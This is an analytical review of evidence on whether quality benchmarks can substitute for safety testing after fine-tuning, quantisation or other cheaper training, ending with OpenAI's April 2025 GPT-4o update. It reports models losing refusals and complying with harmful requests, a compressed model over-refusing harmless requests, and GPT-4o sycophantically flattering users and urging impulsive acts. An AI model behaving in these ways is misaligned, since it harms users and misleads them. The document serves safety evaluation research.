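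The two models were almost equally safe before they were trained on summaries. Afterward, they were almost equally good at the task, but Llama complied with nearly twelve times as many harmful requests as the other model. A team could not have identified which model had a problem from the task scores or the earlier safety scores.

A more recent experiment found much larger losses from much less data. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on 100 or 5,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. They measured compliance with harmful requests on HEx-PHI and general ability on MMLU (knowledge), BoolQ (reading) and ARC-Easy (school science).

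| Model | Training | Harmful compliance | MMLU | BoolQ | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 6.2% | 68.6 | 83.7 | 82.2 |
| | 100 examples, all weights | 75.4% | 55.0 | 75.3 | 70.4 |
| | 100 examples, LoRA | 2.4% | 68.2 | 85.8 | 83.7 |
| | 5,000 examples, LoRA | 44.8% | 65.3 | 86.2 | 76.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 7.3% | 74.3 | 85.9 | 81.7 |
| | 100 examples, all weights | 63.6% | 69.7 | 85.2 | 74.5 |
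| | 100 examples, LoRA | 4.5% | 74.2 | 86.6 | 83.9 |
| | 5,000 examples, LoRA | 9.1% | 71.7 | 86.6 | 79.3 |

The 100-example result is striking, but Guo and colleagues overstate how easily a team could have missed the safety loss. They describe the loss of general ability as mild, yet Llama lost 13.6 points on MMLU, which any team running that test would have noticed. The training was fairly aggressive, with five passes over the data at more than twice the learning rate they used for safety training. With more careful training, the model might have lost less safety and less general ability.

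The LoRA runs with 5,000 examples are closer to what a small company would do, and the damage is harder to see in them. Llama and Qwen lost similar amounts on MMLU, 3.3 and 2.6 points, and both improved slightly on BoolQ, but harmful compliance rose by 38.6 points for Llama and by 1.8 for Qwen. MMLU and BoolQ use questions with fixed answers, so a chat win rate might have moved differently.

Training a model to be safe from the start appears to make its refusals last longer. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained 1.7B-parameter models from scratch. For some of them, they rewrote harmful web text to explain its dangers and added refusals and moral lessons to the pretraining data. After ordinary instruction tuning with safety examples, all the models scored about equally well on safety tests.

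The researchers then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K. Harmful compliance nearly quadrupled in the ordinary model, to 38.8%, but rose only slightly in the models with safety pretraining. Maini and colleagues call the earlier rates near zero, but a rate that nearly quadruples to 38.8% must have started at about 10%. The models scored similarly on standard benchmarks after pretraining, but the researchers don't report general scores after the GSM8K fine-tuning.

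Removing harmful text from the pretraining data didn't help by itself. A model pretrained on only the safest text reached 43.8% after the maths training, slightly worse than the ordinary model. Adding the rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons lowered the rate to 20.0%, and marking harmful passages with a special tag lowered it to about 8%. This is good evidence that durable refusals are possible, but pretraining is the most expensive stage, so the method doesn't help a team that wants to adapt someone else's model cheaply.

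### How harmless training removes refusals

**The first few words** of an answer largely determine whether it is a refusal. In the 2024 study, Qi and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B's chat version began its answers to 96.1% of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they made the base model, which had no safety training, begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its compliance with harmful requests fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. A model can therefore score well on safety tests after training that changes little more than how its answers begin.

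Fine-tuning on harmless examples can easily undo such a change. The answer in every example starts helping straight away, so the model becomes more likely to start that way too, even when it should refuse.

To test this explanation, Qi and colleagues limited how much fine-tuning could change the opening words. Their method multiplies the usual training signal for each token by

weight = 2 / (1 + r^β)

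where r is the probability that the model now gives the token, divided by the probability that the original aligned model gave it. At the start r is 1, so the weight is 1 and training proceeds normally. As the model moves away from its original behaviour, r grows and the weight shrinks. The constant β sets how quickly this happens. The researchers used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. If a token has become ten times as likely as before, its weight is about 0.02 when β is 2, but 0.89 when β is 0.1. The opening therefore stays close to the original while the rest of the answer can change.

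With this limit, Llama's harmful compliance after training on summaries was 3.2% instead of 23.4%, and its task score was 50.1 instead of 51.7. The limit lowered the maths score more, from 41.7 to 37.4. These results support the idea that the opening words matter a great deal, at least in models from 2023 and 2024.

The prompt format could matter because a model learns to refuse in chats, and the markers around each turn may become part of what triggers a refusal. Harmless training in the same format could then weaken that link. To look for such a change in their student models, Budathoki and colleagues measured a "refusal direction", which is a model's average internal activations on harmful prompts minus its average on harmless ones. This direction barely changed after training in the plain format, with a similarity to the original of 0.97 to 0.99, where 1 means no change, but the similarity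 was only 0.53 to 0.75 after training in the chat format.

They suggest training in the plain format and deploying in the chat format. But this may partly move the safety loss to the plain format, which the usual test doesn't cover. When they ran SORRY-Bench in the plain format, the students trained in that format had also become less safe, and Gemma's harmful compliance rose from 19.9% to 41.0%. They also argue that the student's format matters more than the teacher's, yet most of the damage appeared only when both used the chat format. They don't report general scores for the pairs with mismatched formats, so those students may simply have learned less.

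**Overlap between the task and safety** is an older explanation. Some harmless training examples push the model's weights in nearly the same direction as training on harmful answers would. This overlap can make the loss of safety worse, but avoiding it doesn't prevent the loss. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on the 100 Alpaca examples with the least overlap, harmful compliance still reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for random examples. When they measured overlap another way, it reached 66.7%.

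Guo and colleagues instead think that fine-tuned models still recognise harmful requests but no longer act on that recognition. They copied the final layer's activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the final layer's output almost directly determines the next word. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers broader support. It covers 138 fine-tuned models of up to 32B parameters and reports that a simple classifier could still detect harmfulness from the models' internal activations while refusals declined.

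### When safety holds or improves

Fine-tuning on harmless data doesn't always make a model less safe. In *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to fine-tune three aligned models on several specialist datasets. They also had another aligned model, Llama 3.1 8B, rewrite the answers as structured lists with the same meaning. The table shows harmful compliance on 5,000 plainly worded requests. The study didn't include a general benchmark for comparison.

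| Training data | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4% | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Singapore culture | 4.1% | 21.7% | 4.4% |
| Medicine | 15.3% | 41.2% | 11.1% |
| Medicine, rewritten | 4.5% | 37.7% | 6.3% |
| Science and maths | 3.7% | 46.7% | 5.6% |
| Science and maths, rewritten | 1.5% | 12.2% | 5.3% |

Training on the rewritten science answers made Llama and Mistral safer than they had been before any fine-tuning. Li and colleagues attribute this to the format of the answers, but it could also be because an aligned model wrote them, since training on answers close to what a chat model would already say changes the model less.

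Harmful compliance also depended on whether the training answers referred to the model as an AI. Thousands of answers in the Singapore dataset contained phrases such as "as an AI". When the answers were rewritten in a plainer style, Llama's harmful compliance was 3.1% with these phrases and 39.3% without them. Removing such phrases during data cleaning could therefore greatly increase harmful compliance, and might well improve a chat score, because many users find the phrases tiresome.

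Li and colleagues also checked whether reward models could predict which data was safer to train on. Four of the five reward models gave most of the rewritten medical answers lower scores than the originals, although all three language models were safer after training on the rewritten ones. The scores had some predictive value, since training Llama on the highest-scoring medical examples left it safer than training it on the lowest-scoring ones. But rating an answer is different from predicting how training on it will affect refusals.

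Using LoRA on a small dataset also seems to help. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, both models complied with slightly fewer harmful requests after LoRA training on 100 examples. But *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety losses in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B after LoRA training on GSM8K, and much smaller losses when the training also preserved the internal features involved in refusal.

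Extra safety training before fine-tuning can give false reassurance. Guo and colleagues trained a copy of Llama on 256 additional safety examples, which lowered its compliance with harmful requests from 6.2% to zero. After LoRA training on the same 100 harmless examples, this copy complied with 24.5% of harmful requests, about ten times the rate of the model that had the same LoRA training without the extra safety examples. Models therefore need safety testing after fine-tuning, even if they scored perfectly before it.

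Repairing the loss may take little data. Guo and colleagues found that ten safety examples brought harmful compliance back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and that 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Scores on the general tests mostly held up, although one fell by more than ten points in one case. But those tests wouldn't detect over-refusal, which can also bring harmful compliance down to zero.

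## Compressed models and quality scores

Compression raises the same question as cheaper alignment training, which is whether a company can skip the safety test if the quality score has held up. The company compresses a finished model to save memory and computing power, checks that the answers are still about as good, and releases it. Researchers can study compression more cleanly than cheaper training because the original and the compressed copy have had exactly the same alignment training.

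Most of the studies concern quantisation, which stores each of a model's weights with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. The model takes up much less memory, but rounding changes every weight slightly, and these errors can change the model's answers.

### Stable quality, fewer refusals

In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested 51 combinations of model and format across six models. Six combinations served as baselines. Another 34 used GGUF, a popular format for running models on ordinary computers, at levels from about 8 bits down to 2. The remaining 11 used AWQ or GPTQ, two common 4-bit methods. The main quality measure was BERTScore, which uses a small language model to compare an answer with a reference answer.

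In nine of the 45, BERTScore rose or stayed within 2 points of the baseline while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points.

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
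| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GGUF, 3-bit | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GGUF, 2-bit | +2.4 | −12.3 |

The refusal changes are all multiples of 1/220, so the test probably had 220 prompts. If so, the standard error of a difference is at most about 4.8 points. Chance could explain a 12-point fall in one copy out of 45, but not a 55-point fall.

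The result also depends on how one counts refusals. Kadadekar reports that relabelling by a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, left all nine cases in the same category. But by the first judge's count, no 3-bit GGUF copy changed by more than 8.2 points, less than the 10-point fall Kadadekar required, so at least one of the nine is borderline.

A 1B model's BERTScore rose by more than 8 points after 4-bit rounding of its weights, which is odd. Kadadekar ran the GGUF copies with one program and the AWQ and GPTQ copies with others. These programs may format prompts differently, and prompt format had a large effect on refusals in the distillation experiments, so some of the biggest changes might come from the software rather than the rounding. Whatever the cause, a team that approves releases by quality score would have a model that scores higher and refuses far less.

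Kadadekar also looked for a warning sign that would take less work to check than a full safety test. The models' internal refusal direction didn't help, because its similarity to the original stayed above 0.97 even in copies that had lost most of their refusals. The wording of the refusals was more useful, because the damaged copies began them in more varied ways. A score based mainly on these changes flagged all nine cases, plus a tenth that narrowly missed the quality limit, and cleared 23 of the 45 copies. Kadadekar set the cut-offs on the same data, so the score may do worse elsewhere. It also requires collecting the model's answers to harmful requests, which is already much of the work of a safety test.

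Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026), in *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, found a similar split in medicine. They used GPTQ to compress five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. At 4 bits, Qwen2.5 7B's score on MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance exam questions, fell from 29.7% to 29.2%, a relative loss of 1.7%. The share of 450 harmful medical requests that it refused fell from 37.3% to 30.7%, a relative loss of 17.8%.

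The exam result is fairly weak evidence because the questions have four options, so a model that scores 30% is already close to the 25% expected from guessing and has little room to fall. A second exam, MedQA, is more convincing because the model started at 59.6% and lost only 0.7 points. The fall in refusals is about two standard errors, and the researchers singled it out from five models, so chance may have exaggerated it.

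### When the relationship changes between models

A quality score can stand in for a safety test only if the two move together in the model that the team is compressing. Kadadekar paired every quality measure with every safety measure and calculated the correlation separately for each model. In all 36 pairings, the correlation was positive for some models and negative for others. Pooling the models can hide this, as a made-up example shows:

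| | Quality score | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, original | 60 | 50% |
| Model A, compressed | 61 | 30% |
| Model B, original | 80 | 90% |
| Model B, compressed | 78 | 85% |

Across the four rows, quality and refusals have a correlation of 0.95, because model B is better than model A at both. But compressing model A raised its quality by 1 point and cut its refusals by 20. The pooled correlation mostly reflects differences between the two models, but the team needs to know how compression changes a single model. This kind of problem is known as Simpson's paradox.

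Mixed signs in all 36 pairings are close to what chance would produce. If quality and safety were unrelated, each model's correlation would be equally likely to be positive or negative, and all six models would agree in sign only 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%, of the time. About 35 of the 36 pairings would therefore have mixed signs. Kadadekar treats the result as a rough screen because each correlation comes from only a few formats. It doesn't show that higher quality goes with lower safety in any particular model. But if a quality score is unrelated to safety, it still can't serve as a proxy for it.

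Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) give a clearer example in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*. They compressed two models with three 4-bit methods, then measured how often responses to factual questions contained the correct answer and how often responses to 1,067 difficult safety prompts were safe.

| 4-bit method | Llama 3.1 8B: correct | Llama 3.1 8B: safe | Mistral 7B: correct | Mistral 7B: safe |
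|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4% | 93.1% | 71.8% | 84.8% |
| AWQ | 67.2% | 89.5% | 70.8% | 83.1% |
| QuIP# | 66.6% | 84.4% | 69.8% | 79.5% |
| QUIK | 65.5% | 93.3% | 51.9% | 76.4% |

The three compressed copies of Mistral rank in the same order by accuracy as by safety, so a team could have chosen the safest one by accuracy. For Llama, the copies' accuracy scores are within 2 points of one another, and the least accurate copy is the safest. A team that chose a Llama copy by accuracy because this had worked for Mistral would have rejected the safest one.

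### What claims of equivalence rest on

Singh's audit suggests that a stable score is weak evidence that even the ability it measures is unchanged. Median churn was 12%, about five times the median change in accuracy of 2.2 points. In the typical single comparison, churn was closer to four times the change in accuracy.

Newer compression methods disturb models less. Median churn was 13.7% in compressed copies that hobbyists made of 2023-era models, and 4.8% in later releases from one vendor. The median change in accuracy shrank by almost the same factor, from 2.6 points to 0.9. This counts in favour of quality scores, because the group with the smaller change in score also had the smaller change in behaviour.

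Scores for individual models, though, were usually inconclusive. With a margin of 2 points, Singh could certify only 4.9% of the older comparisons and 17.2% of the newer ones as equivalent, and found a detectable difference in another 26.5% and 6.1%, respectively. The rest, about 70% of the older group and 78% of the newer one, had too few items to support either conclusion.

The 16 published claims of equivalence came from research papers, model cards and vendors' documentation. None included a margin set in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and six gave only the measured result as a number. None was published with item-by-item results for the tasks in question, so nobody else could calculate the churn. Singh estimates that, of the 11 claims with enough detail to assess, ten were based on tests with enough items for a 2-point margin. Singh does not call any of the claims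 false.

Singh also found that results can vary between compressed copies of the same model. GPTQ and AWQ decide how to round the weights by running the model on a small sample of text. Singh drew this sample five times from the same source, and in five of eight combinations of model and benchmark, which method was more accurate depended on the draw. Refusals could vary in the same way, so Kadadekar's figures for individual GPTQ and AWQ copies might change if the compression were repeated with a new sample.

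All of Singh's data concern accuracy, so they don't reveal whether a compressed model still refuses what it should.

### When a quality check was enough

Mild compression seems to do little harm. In Kadadekar's study, the four mildest GGUF formats, which keep roughly 4 to 8 bits per weight, changed the judge's count of refusals by less than 3 points in all 22 compressed copies, so none combined stable quality with a large loss of refusals. Twagirayezu and Mitra likewise consider 8-bit GPTQ safe for the models they tested, whose exam scores fell by at most 1.9% in relative terms.

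Quality scores also detect severe damage. Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ copies of Qwen2.5 1.5B lost quality and safety together, so an ordinary quality check would have ruled them out. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) reports the same pattern in Qwen3 1.7B. At 4 bits, the model's harmful compliance rose from 56.7% to 77.6%, and its coding test score fell from 41.5% to 9.2%. Of its answers to the harmful requests, 42% were too repetitive to count as coherent.

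In *MobileAIBench*, Murthy, Yang and colleagues (2024) compressed seven models of up to 7 billion parameters and concluded that the effect on trust and safety was minimal. Their study is the best evidence for relying on a win rate, because they also ran AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. At 4 bits, every model's AlpacaEval score stayed within 2 points of the original, and refusals on Do-Not-Answer, a set of requests that a model should decline, changed by at most 3.2 points. A team relying on the win rate would have been right that refusals changed little, but because no model lost many, the study can't show whether AlpacaEval would have detected a larger loss.

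Two models are exceptions. At 8 bits, Mistral 7B's refusals fell from 58.9% to 39.0% and its AlpacaEval score, a win rate, fell from 12.2 to 8.5, so the benchmark would have detected a problem. Both recovered at 4 bits, which suggests that something other than rounding was wrong with the 8-bit copy. TinyLlama, a 1B model, declined 53% of requests for personal information before compression and 8% at 4 bits. Its AlpacaEval score fell only from 1.5 to 1.3, but it had almost no room to fall.

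### From compression to cheaper training

Kadadekar tested no model larger than 7B. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested models up to 72B, but they compressed the temporary memory a model builds as it processes text, not its weights. At 4 bits, Mistral 7B complied with 15.2% of the harmful requests it had refused before compression, although its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 3%. A 24B Mistral model kept its refusals at the same setting, but at 2 bits, Qwen2.5 72B complied with 98.4% of the requests it had refused. Larger models therefore tolerate more compression but can still lose their refusals.

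These percentages count only refusals that turned into compliance, so they would be above zero even if a model gained as many refusals as it lost. On XSTest, which includes both harmless and harmful requests, Yi 9B at 2 bits went from refusing 2.0% of the harmless requests to 85.2%, and it also complied with 54.9% of the harmful ones it had refused before.

Text similarity, exam accuracy and perplexity also differ from the scores that teams use to check alignment training. Agnihotri and colleagues came closer to those scores by testing Qwen3 4B on InFoBench, an instruction-following benchmark with an LLM judge, and WildChat, a collection of ordinary requests from real users. Each figure below comes from 300 prompts.

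| Format | Instructions followed, InFoBench | Success on WildChat | Harmful compliance, SORRY-Bench | Compliance with deceptive requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.3% | 66.0% | 14.7% | 42.7% |
| 8-bit | 80.3% | 62.7% | 13.3% | 47.0% |
| AWQ | 77.7% | 62.3% | 11.0% | 45.3% |
| Plain 4-bit | 82.3% | 57.7% | 19.0% | 53.7% |

A team choosing among the compressed copies by InFoBench score would have picked the plain 4-bit one, which complied with more harmful and deceptive requests than any other. The standard errors of these differences are 3 to 4 points, so the gaps on InFoBench and SORRY-Bench may be partly chance, but the 11-point rise in compliance with deceptive requests is harder to attribute to chance. The same copy also lost 8.3 points on WildChat, so a broad test of everyday requests would have given the team a warning that InFoBench did not.

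The cause of the loss is different too. Quantisation disturbs all of a model's weights, while a cheaper training recipe can leave out the examples that teach refusal and keep everything that teaches good conversation. The cheaper recipe should therefore be more likely to reduce safety without reducing quality, which would make compression a fairly lenient test of quality scores. But compression can also fail more abruptly. Xu and colleagues found that Gemma 2 9B lost 0.8% of its refusals with a 3-bit memory and 91.8% with a 2-bit one, and there is no particular reason to expect such a sudden drop when a team trims a dataset. Kadadekar's nine cases out of 45 are therefore not an estimate of how often a model trained with a cheaper recipe would lose refusals without a change in its quality score.

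## Released models: leaderboard correlations and the GPT-4o update

Researchers who study compression or cheaper training make the change themselves and measure the result. Released models provide a different kind of evidence. Many have public scores on both chat benchmarks and safety tests, so anyone can check whether the same models do well on both. OpenAI has also explained in detail how a GPT-4o update passed most of its checks and then behaved badly in use.

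### Eight leading models

Feuer and colleagues compared the scores of eight leading models from before 2025 on four leaderboards. Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena rank models by preference, while HELM and LiveBench use questions with known answers. The intervals in this table are approximate and are based on treating the eight models as a random sample from a larger group.

| Pair of leaderboards | Correlation | 95% interval |
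|---|---|---|
| LiveBench and HELM | 0.94 | 0.70 to 0.99 |
| Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena | 0.81 | 0.25 to 0.96 |
| HELM and Chatbot Arena | 0.68 | −0.05 to 0.94 |
| LiveBench and Chatbot Arena | 0.65 | −0.10 to 0.93 |
| LiveBench and Arena-Hard | 0.51 | −0.30 to 0.89 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard | 0.40 | −0.42 to 0.86 |

Leaderboards of the same type correlate most strongly, which fits the evidence that style has a large effect on automated judges' scores. But eight models are too few to conclude much more. The correlation of 0.40 between HELM and Arena-Hard is compatible with anything from a moderate negative relationship to a strong positive one. All eight models also ranked near the top, and correlations tend to shrink when models are close in ability, so including weaker models would probably raise the HELM and Arena-Hard correlation.

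*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that correlations across a small group of models can mislead. The researchers compared two safety tests for AI agents. One measures how often a model correctly recognises harmless behaviour in records of other agents' actions, and the other measures how far a model gets with harmful tasks. The correlation between the safety scores was −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but 0.02 across 18 models. When the researchers drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

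Feuer and colleagues' comparison has a more basic limit for anyone worried about refusals, because none of the four leaderboards is a safety test.

### Safety scores that follow general ability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) provides the best case for relying on general benchmarks. It found that around half of the safety benchmarks it examined correlated strongly with general ability. If more capable models tend to be safer, a good general score is at least some evidence of safety.

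To measure general ability, they took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and maths. They put the scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum that varies most from model to model. This sum, which they called the capabilities score, captured about 71% of the variation in all the scores. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking by capabilities score and their ranking on each safety benchmark, where a higher score always meant safer.

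They treated correlations below 0.4 as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities score |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Chat quality, scored by an LLM judge | 0.79 |
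| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 0.78 |
| Chatbot Arena | Chat quality, by human votes | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment in decisions about people | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get round refusals | −0.31 |
| TAP | Resisting jailbreaks written by another model | −0.43 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Ethical conduct in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's own opinion back | −0.67 |
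| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.81 to −0.88 |

The "around half" is less encouraging given which tests it includes. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena are themselves among them, because Ren and colleagues counted them as tests of alignment with human preferences. QuALITY and GPQA are included because researchers use them in experiments on supervising very capable models, but both are ordinary question-answering tests. ETHICS and TruthfulQA mostly reward knowing the right answer, so they measure something closer to accuracy than to honesty. The jailbreak tests, which are the closest to robustness, correlated negatively with general ability.

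A correlation with general ability also isn't the same as a correlation with a chat score. If two tests have correlations a and b with the capabilities score, the correlation between the two tests must lie in the range

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

This gives a correlation between 0.28 and almost 1 for MT-Bench and TruthfulQA, and between −0.98 and −0.07 for MT-Bench and the sycophancy test. So if all the tests covered the same models, as the method describes, models with higher MT-Bench scores tended to be more sycophantic, though perhaps only slightly.

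Ren and colleagues warned that a developer could train a more capable model, see its "safety" scores rise and advertise this as progress on safety. They weren't trying to show that general scores can replace safety tests, but a team could see the same correlations as a reason to skip those tests.

### Between models and within one model

A team that changes its alignment recipe usually keeps the same base model. The correlations above come from models that differ greatly in size, training compute and developer, and they needn't hold when only the recipe changes. Suppose a developer trains three base models of different sizes, each with a full recipe and a cheaper one:

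| Base model | Recipe | General score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Full | 40 | 60 |
| Small | Cheaper | 41 | 50 |
| Medium | Full | 60 | 75 |
| Medium | Cheaper | 61 | 65 |
| Large | Full | 80 | 90 |
| Large | Cheaper | 81 | 80 |

Across the six models, the correlation between general and safety scores is 0.91. A straight line fitted to these results predicts a safety score 0.74 points higher for each additional point of general score. But on every base model, the cheaper recipe raises the general score by 1 point and lowers the safety score by 10.

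This is Simpson's paradox again. To calculate the correlation, we first multiply each model's difference from the average general score by its difference from the average safety score, then add up the results. The total is 1,185, with 1,200 coming from differences between the base models and −15 from differences between the recipes. The recipes hardly affect the total because they change general scores by only 1 point, while the base models' general scores are up to 40 points apart. The −15 is the relevant figure for a team choosing between recipes for one base model.

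The opposite can also happen, as Ren and colleagues point out with the Brier score, a measure of how well a model's confidence matches its results. In the simplest case, a model states the same confidence c for every answer and is right a share p of the time. Its Brier score, where lower is better, is then

(p − c)² + p(1 − p)

The first term measures how far the model's confidence is from its accuracy, and the second depends only on accuracy. Two models that are right 60% and 90% of the time, with confidence to match, are both perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09. Across chat models, the Brier score on a knowledge test mostly reflected accuracy, with a correlation of 0.955, while a measure of the first term alone had a correlation of only 0.20 with accuracy. The Brier score is therefore a poor guide to calibration when comparing different models. It works well when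 a team adjusts one model's confidence without changing its accuracy, because the second term stays fixed.

In the controlled experiments, the Tülu and Nous Hermes models shared a base and nearly tied on AlpacaEval and IFEval, but their safety averages were 22 points apart. Among compressed models, quality and safety were positively related in some and negatively related in others.

Wang and colleagues looked for something similar among 41 released models from 12 developers. They measured general ability with two knowledge tests. To measure safety, they tested whether a model avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios and whether it resisted jailbreaks. Within the six developers with at least four models each, the correlation between ability and safety averaged −0.14 for the scenarios and 0.26 for the jailbreaks, and its sign varied from developer to developer. After adjusting for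 ability, they found that the developer accounted for roughly 34% of the variation in the models' safety ranks for the scenarios and 57% for the jailbreaks.

A developer's training choices seem to matter a good deal for safety in ways that general ability doesn't capture. However, a correlation based on four or five models is very noisy. Models from one developer also differ in size and age, not only in training recipe, and the study used knowledge tests rather than chat win rates.

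### Correlations in newer models

The models in *Safetywashing* are now old, but newer studies have found similar results. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. Benchmarks of different abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, ranked the models in much the same order, but safety benchmarks often ranked them differently, even when they were meant to measure the same thing. Some safety benchmarks, including those for ethics, bias and privacy, were more strongly related to the ability benchmarks than to one another. The findings held when the researchers analysed models from before and after October 2024 separately.

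They also found that models' accuracy on BBQ, the social bias test, correlated more strongly with their reasoning scores than with their scores on other bias tests. BBQ's questions describe ambiguous situations, and a model that reasons badly can choose a stereotyped answer by mistake. BBQ appears to make up nearly half of the safety score that Feuer and colleagues used to compare training datasets, so some of the safety they credited to larger datasets may have been better reasoning.

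Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks scored by an LLM judge tended to rank models similarly, whatever the benchmarks were meant to measure. When they separated judged benchmarks from all others, a shared format strongly predicted that two benchmarks' rankings would agree, while a shared subject didn't predict agreement at all. A chat win rate and a judged safety test could therefore agree partly because an LLM judge scored both.

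Safety also has several parts, and a model that does well on one doesn't necessarily do well on the others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed ten ability benchmarks across 156 models and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) did a similar analysis of eight safety benchmarks across 134 models, and a single factor explained only 47%. Three factors, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost uncorrelated (0.01).

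Desai and colleagues found that models which refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found the same pattern, with correlations of −0.67 to −0.77 between scores on two tests of refusing harmful requests and scores on a test of answering harmless ones. If two tests have a correlation of ρ with each other, no third score can have a correlation above √((1 + ρ)/2) with both of them. With ρ at −0.67, the limit is about 0.41. Across these models, no general score could have closely tracked both how well a model refuses harmful requests and how well it answers harmless ones.

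The negative correlation describes only the released models. A developer can still improve both halves in the same model.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, general checks failed to catch that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o had made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* describes the answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous", so the problem was partly a failure of honesty. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

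OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday its staff could see that something was wrong, and that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the effect. On Monday they started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update had gone through several kinds of check before release:

| Check | What it covered | What it showed |
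|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good results |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes subjects such as suicide | Nothing about sycophancy, which no release test tracked |
| Expert testing | Experienced staff talking to the model | Some testers said it felt slightly off |
| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

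OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but that research hadn't led to a test that a new model had to pass. Nobody had asked the expert testers to look for sycophancy, and some of them were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because a few people had a bad feeling about it. It released the update, mainly because of the A/B test, and later called this "the wrong call".

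OpenAI thinks several changes combined to make the update sycophantic. The update made more use of user feedback, memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. One of them added a training reward for answers like those users had given a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that separated the effects of the changes.

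If the explanation is right, the A/B test could hardly have detected the problem, because it measured thumbs-up ratings and preferences, and training had just made the model better at earning thumbs-up ratings. A good result was likely whether or not the answers had become more honest.

Few ordinary prompts call for a refusal, but sycophancy can affect any conversation in which a user shares a plan, an opinion or a draft, so ordinary users gave the model many chances to be sycophantic. The A/B test failed because its scoring favoured sycophancy.

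In the GPT-4o update, OpenAI added training signals to improve the model's personality, and nothing suggests that it was trying to save money. The case is still relevant because a team with a cheaper training recipe would use the same kinds of check. OpenAI didn't publish the scores or name the offline benchmarks, so we can't tell how the update would have done on AlpacaEval or Arena-Hard.

We also can't estimate how often such checks fail, because we know of only one failure among the five major updates OpenAI says it had released to GPT-4o since May 2024. Outsiders know about this one because it was so obvious to users. Users would have commented much less on a model that had become slightly worse at refusing dangerous requests.

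### What OpenAI promised and what it now reports

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said it would treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was indirect or qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It promised to give more weight to expert testing, let volunteers try some models early, and publish the known limitations of each update.

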